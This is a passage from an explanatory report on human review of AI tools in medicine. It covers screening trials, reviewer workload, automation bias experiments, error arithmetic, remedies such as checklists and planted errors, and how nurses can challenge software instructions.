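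Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure but doesn't prove that it is better.

Screening found 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the extra cancers shouldn't all be counted as missed diagnoses avoided. Many of the other tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

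In MASAI, a radiologist examines every image directly, whereas g-AMIE's reviewer starts from a finished draft. MASAI also uses software to direct the second reader to the cases where another look is most likely to help, while g-AMIE's sign-off requires the same amount of checking for every case.

Other programmes have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. It advises against combining this result with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark cut the workload by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, but stresses that the benefit depends on the tool and how a programme integrates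 it.

An online clinic could copy the idea by giving every case a short check and the riskiest ones a second reviewer, but it would need a risk score that works. Screening programmes can test their scores because they eventually learn which women had cancer. The clinic would have to show from its own past cases that the software's mistakes were concentrated among the cases scored as risky. If the mistakes were spread evenly, the second reviewer would catch no more of them than by checking cases at random.

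### What happens when volume doubles

At four minutes a case, one doctor can review 15 cases an hour. With 12 arriving, she is busy 80% of the time, which may look like wasted capacity to a manager. But cases arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. A standard formula for queues estimates the average wait before review begins:

wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times. At 12 cases an hour, u is 0.8 and the average wait is 16 minutes. At 14 an hour, the doctor can still keep up, but she is busy 93% of the time and the average wait rises to 56 minutes.

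Now suppose the clinic advertises and volume doubles to 24 cases an hour, while the number of reviewers stays the same. Nine more cases arrive each hour than the doctor can review. After a four-hour session, 36 patients are waiting, and the last of them won't get a reply for almost two and a half hours, even if no one else writes. To keep pace, she would have to cut each review to two and a half minutes, with no breaks. She would probably do that by reading only the draft and not the conversation behind it, so she could no longer tell whether the software had left something out.

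This change can happen without anyone deciding on it, and the clinic's records would still show that a doctor had approved every message. The clinic would do better to choose openly between hiring a second reviewer, accepting fewer patients, letting the software do less, and reviewing some cases differently.

The last option can save a lot of time. If a quarter of the 24 cases involve new symptoms or medicines, the doctor could review those six before release, which takes 24 minutes. She could check one in 10 of the other 18 afterwards, which takes about seven. The total of 31 minutes is less than the 48 she spent before volume doubled. But the clinic would be sending 18 messages an hour that no doctor had read beforehand, so this option depends on those messages being low-risk and correctly sorted.

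These figures depend heavily on the review time, so a clinic should time its own reviewers, including on difficult cases, before it signs a contract. Four minutes is plausible for a short message. If a full history took 12 minutes to review, one doctor could manage only five an hour, and the clinic would need three doctors even at the original volume.

### Review screens and reviewing jobs

A well-designed screen can shorten a review without making it less thorough. Vedadi and colleagues worked with 10 outpatient physicians to design a review screen that shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The reviewer can edit any part of the note or message, and can check a doubtful statement against the patient's own words without opening another window.

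Even so, reviewing took considerable effort. The physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, particularly by removing its justification for the diagnosis. Explanations can help a reviewer judge a case, but they also give her more to read. A sensible design might keep the note short, let her open the reasoning when she wants it, and mark the sentences in the conversation that support each finding. It should also let her question the patient, which the study's physicians could not do.

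Even with a better screen, people may not be able to keep reviewing well for months. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI assistant for a statistics course. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week for three months, alongside their teaching. Their work resembles retrospective review of a sample, although they were advanced computing students rather than clinicians, and a bad answer about statistics can't injure anyone.

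The workload was manageable, but it bothered the tutors that the work was repetitive, that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and that they had little contact with the students. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also disagreed about what the assistant should be doing, and one noticed having treated the same behaviour as a fault in one chat and as correct in another.

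In week nine the researchers changed the screen so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. The tutors most valued choosing their cases and sharing them with colleagues. A clinic could easily offer both, but it would still need to assign some cases at random to estimate an error rate.

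Even with the new screen, the tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. They wanted to see their comments continuously improve the assistant, but it was revised only once in three months. A clinic could tell its reviewers each month which of their corrections had led to a change and which the supplier had refused to make. The tutors also needed a standard for what counted as a good answer, which the screen couldn't provide. Faas and colleagues conclude that whoever is responsible for the system has to set that standard, because otherwise whichever reviewer opens the conversation will decide.

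Someone watching live can see the effect of stepping in, but that would not necessarily make it a better job. Faas and colleagues note that attention drifts when little happens, and little happened in most of the Boston conversations. With either arrangement, mixing reviewing with other clinical work probably helps. The tutors reviewed alongside their main job of teaching, which kept them in contact with students. A doctor who spent all day approving messages would not have that contact with patients.

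## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps them

Even with enough time and a good screen, doctors miss many of the errors in AI-written drafts. In an experiment published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

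The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and on average missed two thirds of the wrong ones. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the wrong drafts unchanged. Only five noticed the problem in a reply about a child, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

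The experiment was small, and all the physicians worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. Some probably would have. But three quarters of these reviewers missed it, and a clinic that pays for review before release is relying on the reviewer to catch this kind of case.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine with too little checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning of it.

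### Anchoring, rare errors and haste

A doctor who opens a finished draft tends to ask whether it is acceptable, when she should ask what the patient needs. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's answers shift towards the first one they see. The advice about stomach viruses was reasonable for a child with a stomach virus, so a doctor who read it before making up her mind had a plausible explanation and little reason to look for another.

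Fluent writing may make automation bias worse. Sarah Preum of Dartmouth, whose team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations, told Patient Care Online (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The AI drafts often lacked clinical context. The link to automation bias is a reasonable suspicion, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly.

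Reviewers also stop looking when they rarely find errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their experiment because most of the drafts were fine. Yet more than one draft in five was wrong, which is probably far more than a doctor would see in a real inbox. If attention falls as errors become rarer, doctors could miss more than two thirds of errors in practice.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research finding that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot on their minds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they also defer more to software when its output is hard to verify. For example, a doctor can see at a glance that a reply is rude, but she has to open the medication list to find out that it gives the wrong dose, and she may not do that at the end of a long evening.

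### Errors that leave nothing on the page

Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than false statements. A reviewer can at least see a draft's mention of an operation the patient never had, but nothing in the draft shows that it leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The reviewer can find that omission only by knowing that the allergy should be there.

Omissions seem to be more common than invented content in clinical text. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites an evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues of 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 25 had omissions and only two had invented content. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 written comments on chart summaries and complained of missing information more often than of inventions. They did find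 some dangerous inventions, including a summary that described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when the record listed it as moderate.

The worst errors are also mostly omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with specialists rating thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test that the AI should have recommended. A reviewer who checks only for false statements would miss nearly all of these omissions.

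### Experiments with misleading advice

In the classic demonstration, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, but not nearly enough. Sánchez reports that very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%.

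In a much larger experiment at Ohio State University, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were that each patient would deteriorate. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI output, a predicted risk of an emergency, highlighted data relevant to the patient's state, or both the prediction and the highlighted data. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants performed 53–67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

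The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants without AI found easy. When other participants saw the same cases with a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, even though they had the skill to get these cases right. The highlighted data didn't help, even when it contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, overrode everything else (Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025)). On a ward, a nurse could also look at the patient, which might make her harder to mislead. The experiment included so few licensed nurses that its results mostly reflect how students performed.

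Qualified doctors with training in AI can also be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), and about 70% did. The half who received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

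Doctors and software find some of the same cases hard, so a mistake they share isn't always due to automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 56%, but in a study this small it could be due to chance. One of the authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

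The same study found that doctors using the assistant had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. So AI can make doctors better on average and still lead them into mistakes they would have avoided alone.

### How many errors reach patients

The number of wrong drafts that get past a reviewer is the total number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those she misses. If 5% of a clinic's 1,000 drafts are wrong and she misses half of those, 25 wrong messages reach patients (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5).

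| Situation | Drafts | Share wrong | Share of errors missed | Wrong messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| Current model, reviewers like those in Biro's experiment | 1,000 | 5% | 67% | 33 |
| Better model, equally careful review | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Better model, careless review | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 18 |
| Better model, careless review, twice the volume | 2,000 | 2% | 90% | 36 |

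The better model makes 60% fewer errors, but if reviewers come to trust it and go from missing 50% of errors to missing 90%, the number of wrong messages sent falls by only 28%. If the clinic then doubles its message volume because the system seems to be working well, it sends more wrong messages than before.

Careless review can't cancel a large enough improvement in the model. If a reviewer already misses half the errors, missing all of them would only double the number that get through. So at the same volume, a model with less than half the old error rate will send fewer wrong messages, even if nobody reviews them.

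But the total doesn't show how serious the errors are. Suppose 10 of the old model's 50 errors were dangerous, and the better model eliminates 30 errors, all of them harmless and most of them typos or outdated facts. When reviewers missed half of all errors, five dangerous messages got through. Now that they miss 90%, nine do, although the total number of wrong messages that get through has fallen from 25 to 18. Software could plausibly improve this way, because avoiding dangerous omissions often depends on details of the patient's history that are harder to get right than spelling. And the physicians in Biro's experiment showed little sign of catching dangerous errors more often than trivial ones.

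Low error rates can mislead when they are measured per sentence, because each note has many sentences. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. Of these inventions, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment (cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*). At 20 sentences per note, 1,000 notes would contain about 294 inventions, including roughly 129 important ones. A reviewer who caught half of the important ones would still miss about 65. The rate is an average over 18 experimental set-ups, so a well-tuned product should do better, but a clinic should ask whether a supplier's error rate is per sentence or per note.

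### Judging the case before seeing the output

If anchoring is the problem, the obvious remedy is for clinicians to reach their own view first. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people who had to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation were less likely to over-rely on it, but the evidence from doctors is less encouraging.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered, then saw the analysis and could revise. The answer-first group scored 82% and the AI-first group 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to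 a patient.

Everett's trial isn't a fair test of whether judging first helps doctors catch errors. The AI on its own scored nearly 90%, so a physician who deferred to it would have done well. The comparison might have come out quite differently in cases where the AI was wrong. After seeing the AI's output, the physicians who had judged first improved their answers on key decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

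In another recent study, physicians often deferred to an AI system's wrong answer even though they had answered first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions, then showed them the answer of an AI system called CORA and let them change their own. In 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer.

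Judging first is still worthwhile for work that is hard to undo, if the clinician doesn't tell the AI her view before it gives its own. When Everett's physicians gave the AI their answers before it analysed the case, its list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion is much less useful when the first has influenced it. In a busy inbox, a full independent assessment of each message would use up the time that the software was supposed to save. The doctor could instead read the patient's message before the draft appears and record only how soon the patient needs to be seen. That takes a few seconds, and it might have caught the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. None of these studies tested such a short assessment.

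### Explanations, sources and warnings

Explanations of AI recommendations may not help clinicians spot mistakes, though suppliers often promise they will. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect (*AI Consilium*, 2026). *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones didn't significantly improve it. The students weren't reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

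The form of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What the radiologists saw | The AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
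|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points, possibly chance | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list resembles the way doctors normally work, and it misled them most often. Perhaps a list looks as if somebody has already considered the alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but partly because the AI was right more often when it produced that reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the advantage was no longer significant.

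*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This may explain the conflicting results. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the scan. The students in Teng's trial didn't know enough to check the reasoning, so a bad explanation made a wrong answer more convincing.

Source passages are easier to check, and they helped the physicians in Chanda's study up to a point. CORA displays extracts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports beside its answer. After physicians saw the answer and its sources, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Whether the sources supported CORA's answer was a useful clue to whether it was right. When most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one source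 supported the answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when none did.

Physicians were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 such decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA's error. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more convincing for other reasons. Even a genuine guideline extract may apply to a different kind of patient, so a doctor should check whether it fits hers before changing her answer.

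Links to sources also do little to help doctors notice omissions, because missing information has no link to check. For drafts and summaries, it would make sense to show the doctor which recent results and diagnoses the software left out.

The most promising test of a remedy is a second trial from Lahore, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, significant errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, supplied by three language models from different families, of how likely the advice was to be correct. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage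 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

Unlike a general instruction to be careful, this warning system shows the doctor where to look. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Half the advice in the trial was also wrong by design, so there were many errors to flag. In an inbox with one bad draft in 50, most red lights might be false alarms, and a green light on a dangerous draft could make the doctor check less. Models from different companies can also miss the same errors. A clinic that wants such a system should first test it on the clinic's own past errors to see how many would have shown green.

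### Checklists, smaller batches and planted errors

Checklists, limits on batch size and planted errors could help reviewers because they address a known cause of missed errors. None of the trials described above tested them as remedies, so the case for them here is based on reasoning.

A checklist helps reviewers catch omissions because it prompts them to look for things the draft may have left out. Three questions would probably be enough for patient messages. Does the patient describe anything that could be an emergency? Has the draft answered everything she asked? Which medicine or illness in her record would change the advice? A long list would take more time, and doctors would be more likely to tick items without reading, particularly with 40 messages waiting.

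Limiting the batch is meant to counter fatigue and low vigilance. A doctor might review for half an hour, see patients, and come back to the queue later. Patients then wait longer, so urgent messages need another route. A clinic can find a suitable limit by checking whether its reviewers miss more errors late in a session than at the start.

A team needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss, and the most direct way to find out is to plant some. Someone adds a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, with a lock that stops them from ever reaching a patient, and counts how many the reviewers pass. The reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. If a doctor misses 10 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so showing whether a new screen or checklist had helped would take months of testing or pooled results from several doctors.

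Knowing that a test could come at any time may keep airport security staff alert, and the same might be true of doctors. But planted errors won't necessarily sharpen attention by themselves. In Biro's study, physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which were wrong, and still missed most of the wrong ones. Quick feedback after each miss would probably help more, because it shows doctors what kind of error they overlook.

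### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also reject correct advice. In Chanda's study, physicians stuck to their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong and CORA was right. Clinical officers at Penda Health also turned down much sound advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms are a common reason why people stop using a reliable aid, which is another reason not to cover a screen with warnings.

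Bad edits can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 25. If she also spoils 3% of the 950 good drafts, she introduces about 28 new errors, and patients would have received fewer wrong messages if she had sent everything unread. In general, if a share e of drafts is wrong and she misses a share m of those, review reduces the number of errors only while the share of good drafts she spoils is below

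e × (1 − m) / (1 − e)

If 5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer misses half of those errors, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 2.6% of the correct drafts. If 1% are wrong, the limit falls to 0.5%. As the software improves, reviewers therefore have less room for unnecessary edits. Physicians' edits to g-AMIE's drafts fit this pattern, worsening the diagnosis more often than they improved it. However, the formula counts all errors equally. A doctor who makes five replies slightly worse has still done her job if she stops one that would have kept a patient with a blood clot at home.

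The same arithmetic helps explain why a doctor with AI can do worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts. Everett's collaborative version narrowed the gap until it was no longer statistically significant, but the AI alone still had the highest average score in that trial.

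Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans for cases from their test, some without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any resource they liked. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still worse than many AI systems alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI per case, and they often left out valuable actions it suggested. The physicians also thought of things the AI missed. If they had kept their own good ideas and added the AI's, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI.

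All these comparisons somewhat favour the software, because the cases are written out with the relevant facts already collected. A doctor in a clinic has to find those facts, and may also know that the patient can't afford the test or won't take the tablet. Still, the comparisons suggest that a reviewer should need a reason to delete a suggestion as well as to accept one. Before she signs a plan, the screen could show her the two or three most important suggestions she has left out. She would then have to decide against them, whereas now she may just forget them.

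## Questioning the software, escalating and recording the decision

A nurse may have less freedom to reject an instruction from software than a doctor has to delete a drafted reply, because her manager might expect her to follow the instruction. Hundreds of hospitals use programs that monitor vital signs, flag emergencies and trigger step-by-step care plans, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. Other programs assign shifts. In some hospitals, "virtual nurses" at a remote site send bedside nurses to a patient's room.

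### Software that assigns work to staff

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a night shift worked by Susan, an invented nurse whose experiences come from several real ones. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the AI industry, published the report in November 2026. Susan had asked not to work the shift, but all week she couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling system. While she is checking one patient, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns sends her to another who might fall. She also corrects AI-written summaries and orders. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

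Wells and Park drew on focus groups, a workshop, and news and industry sources. The focus groups included 16 registered nurses in six states and the workshop about 60 nurses, all members of the union National Nurses United, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report. Nurses said that Timpani, a scheduling tool used in more than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals, had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored leave requests and once left an intensive care unit badly understaffed.

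Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common such problems are. The nurses they sampled also belong to a union that campaigns against hospital AI, so they were probably more likely than other nurses to have complaints. The report is still reasonable evidence that these problems happen.

HCA replied that 16 union members can't settle whether the software works, and that the software has saved nurse managers a lot of time. In its own magazine, HCA quotes a neonatal unit coordinator who finds Timpani easy to use and says it simplifies requests for time off. Nurse leaders at Cleveland Clinic say that a staffing system built with the software company Palantir replaced hours of phone calls and is more accurate. These accounts come from the organisations that chose the tools, and largely from people who draw up schedules. Both sides may be right, because a tool can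 save a manager hours and still leave a nurse with nobody to ask about her sixth shift.

Some nursing leaders also see promise in clinical alerts. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, described a patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 125 over six hours. A nurse may react only to the last number, whereas software can detect the trend and connect it with an old infection that the patient forgot to mention. Goettl also worries that companies design tools without involving nurses and then hand them over as extra work (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*).

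### Accountability without the power to refuse

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

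Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives Hart's side of the story, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. Nobody can know what effect the fluid would have had. But Hart had a clear clinical reason to object, and his colleague at first treated the objection as disobedience. It took a doctor who happened to be within earshot to resolve the argument.

A nurse who believes the software's instruction is dangerous can't do her job properly whether she follows it or refuses. If she follows it and the patient comes to harm, she has to explain why she ignored her own judgment. If she refuses, her employer may discipline her, and if the software was right, she also has to answer for the delay. She is protected only if she follows the instruction and it turns out to be right, which she can't control. To hold her accountable fairly, the hospital must let her refuse an unsafe instruction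 and give her someone to call who can change it.

Some employers may discourage refusal in less obvious ways. Pa Vue, a call-centre nurse and union representative at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, told The Markup that she had seen nurses get lower performance scores for going against the software's recommendations (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). Kaiser says its call-centre tools support quality assurance and have human oversight. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, two thirds of more than 2,000 nurses said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. The survey can't show who was right, but it suggests disagreement is common enough for hospitals to plan for it.

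California has dealt with half of this problem. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to let licensed staff exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of a July version. It also bars AI from directing unlicensed staff to do work that requires a licence, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, which describes the version that lawmakers passed. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could cover already regulated tools, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in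 healthcare* (2026). The law takes effect in January.

The vetoed bill would have authorised care workers to override decision-support software when they judged this appropriate for the patient, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It would also have banned employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. Without that ban, a nurse who refuses an instruction has to depend on general employment law, her union contract and her hospital's policy.

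Staff who have the right to override the software may also reject correct advice. Clinical officers at Penda Health and physicians in several experiments often rejected sound advice, and ignoring a correct sepsis alert can kill a patient. A hospital therefore needs to protect staff who disagree with the software and ensure that each disagreement is checked promptly.

### A procedure for disagreement

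The procedure below has five steps. It rests on reasoning, and no trial has tested it as a whole.

1. Check the patient. An alert can be wrong and the patient still be in danger, so anyone who looks seriously ill needs emergency help before anyone investigates the software.
2. Check the data behind the output. Look for a wrong measurement, a missing result, an old medication list or another patient's information.
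3. Decide whether delay or action is safer. If the instruction has several parts, decide this for each part separately.
4. Override or escalate. Staff can override an instruction within their own authority. Otherwise they hold the part they think is unsafe and call someone who can change it, with a deadline for the reply.
5. Get a second review if a wrong decision either way could cause severe harm.

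Pan and colleagues offer some support for the last two steps. They want any conflict between an AI output and a clinician's judgment to start an escalation route the institution has set up in advance. A nurse shouldn't have to work out whom to call during an argument at the bedside. The paper's verification triggers reserve second reviews for the more dangerous cases.

### A sepsis alert that the nurse doubts

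Suppose a 74-year-old man with heart failure is on a medical ward. At 2:10 pm, his nurse gets a software alert that he has a high risk of sepsis. Under the hospital's protocol, she should take blood samples, start an antibiotic that a doctor has approved for such cases, and give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is 2.1 litres for this 70-kilogram patient. She has doubts because he was joking with her at lunch and his heart may not cope with so much fluid.

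| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 pm | Bedside nurse | Goes to see him. He is alert but more breathless than at lunch. His temperature is 38.2°C, his pulse 104 and his blood pressure 112/66. |
| 2:14 pm | Bedside nurse and assistant | Find that the software used a blood pressure of 82/50 from 1:50 pm. The assistant remembers that the cuff had slipped. His pulse and temperature really have been rising since morning. |
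| 2:17 pm | Bedside nurse | Takes the blood samples, holds the fluid and antibiotic, and calls the ward doctor. |
| 2:19 pm | Charge nurse | Covers her other patients. Will call the rapid-response team if he gets worse or the doctor hasn't come by 2:30. |
| 2:20 pm | Virtual nurse | Marks the alert as under review, so that nobody sends it again, and watches his oxygen level. |
| 2:27 pm | Ward doctor | Examines him, suspects pneumonia, and orders the antibiotic and 250 millilitres of fluid, followed by another examination. |
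| 2:35 pm | Senior doctor | Reviews the plan by phone, because too much or too little fluid could do him serious harm. |
| Next day | Clinical lead for the software | Reads the nurse's report and asks whether the protocol needs a separate rule for heart failure. |

The software was probably right about the infection, although one of its numbers was wrong. The nurse was right about the fluid, but the patient's good mood at lunch had made her doubt the whole alert too much. Once she found the bad reading, she could easily have dismissed the warning as a false alarm, even though the rising pulse and temperature were a good reason not to.

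She split the protocol into parts, so she didn't have to decide whether the alert as a whole was right. Blood samples do little harm, so they make sense even if only one alert in four is correct. Two litres of fluid could put this man in intensive care, and his blood pressure was normal, so waiting 10 minutes for a doctor was the safer choice. If it really had been 82/50, she would have called the rapid-response team straight away. Holding the antibiotic for the same 10 minutes is harder to defend. A hospital might reasonably want nurses to start it unless the patient has an allergy.

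When she calls the doctor, she needs to say what the software told her to do, what she found, what she is holding off on and when she needs an answer. If she says only "The sepsis alert has gone off again", he may finish what he is doing first.

The charge nurse has a different job from the one in Hart's story. She makes sure that someone qualified quickly decides who is right about the fluid, and that the nurse's other patients have cover in the meantime. She doesn't have to make the decision about the fluid herself.

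The procedure also works for scheduling. If software leaves an intensive care unit two nurses short, the charge nurse checks how sick the patients are, looks for leave that the program missed, and decides whether the unit can safely take another admission. Then she calls a manager who can change the schedule that night. Susan's hospital seems to have had no manager who could do this.

### What physicians and nurses say they need

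*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Few AI agents were in use, so most of what the participants said about them was prediction. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers defined agentic AI for them before asking for their views. The study is still useful as a list of what clinicians expect to need before they have to work with AI agents.

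Participants expected to stay responsible for whatever the software did. One nurse said that a harmed patient would complain to the staff, not to the AI. Another wanted to know why the system was doing something and "what I can do if I disagree". Participants asked for clear limits on what software may do alone, a way to trace its actions afterwards, training in how it fails, and a say in how their workplace introduces it. A nurse predicted that without training and involvement, staff would either reject the software or trust it blindly.

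Many also doubted that the AI would save them much work. The study calls the work of checking and correcting AI "second-order workload". One nurse feared never being "fully 'done'", because the system would keep running after she had finished her own tasks and she might still need to step in. A hospital could reduce that worry by naming who watches the agent on each shift, so that everyone else can stop thinking about it when they go home.

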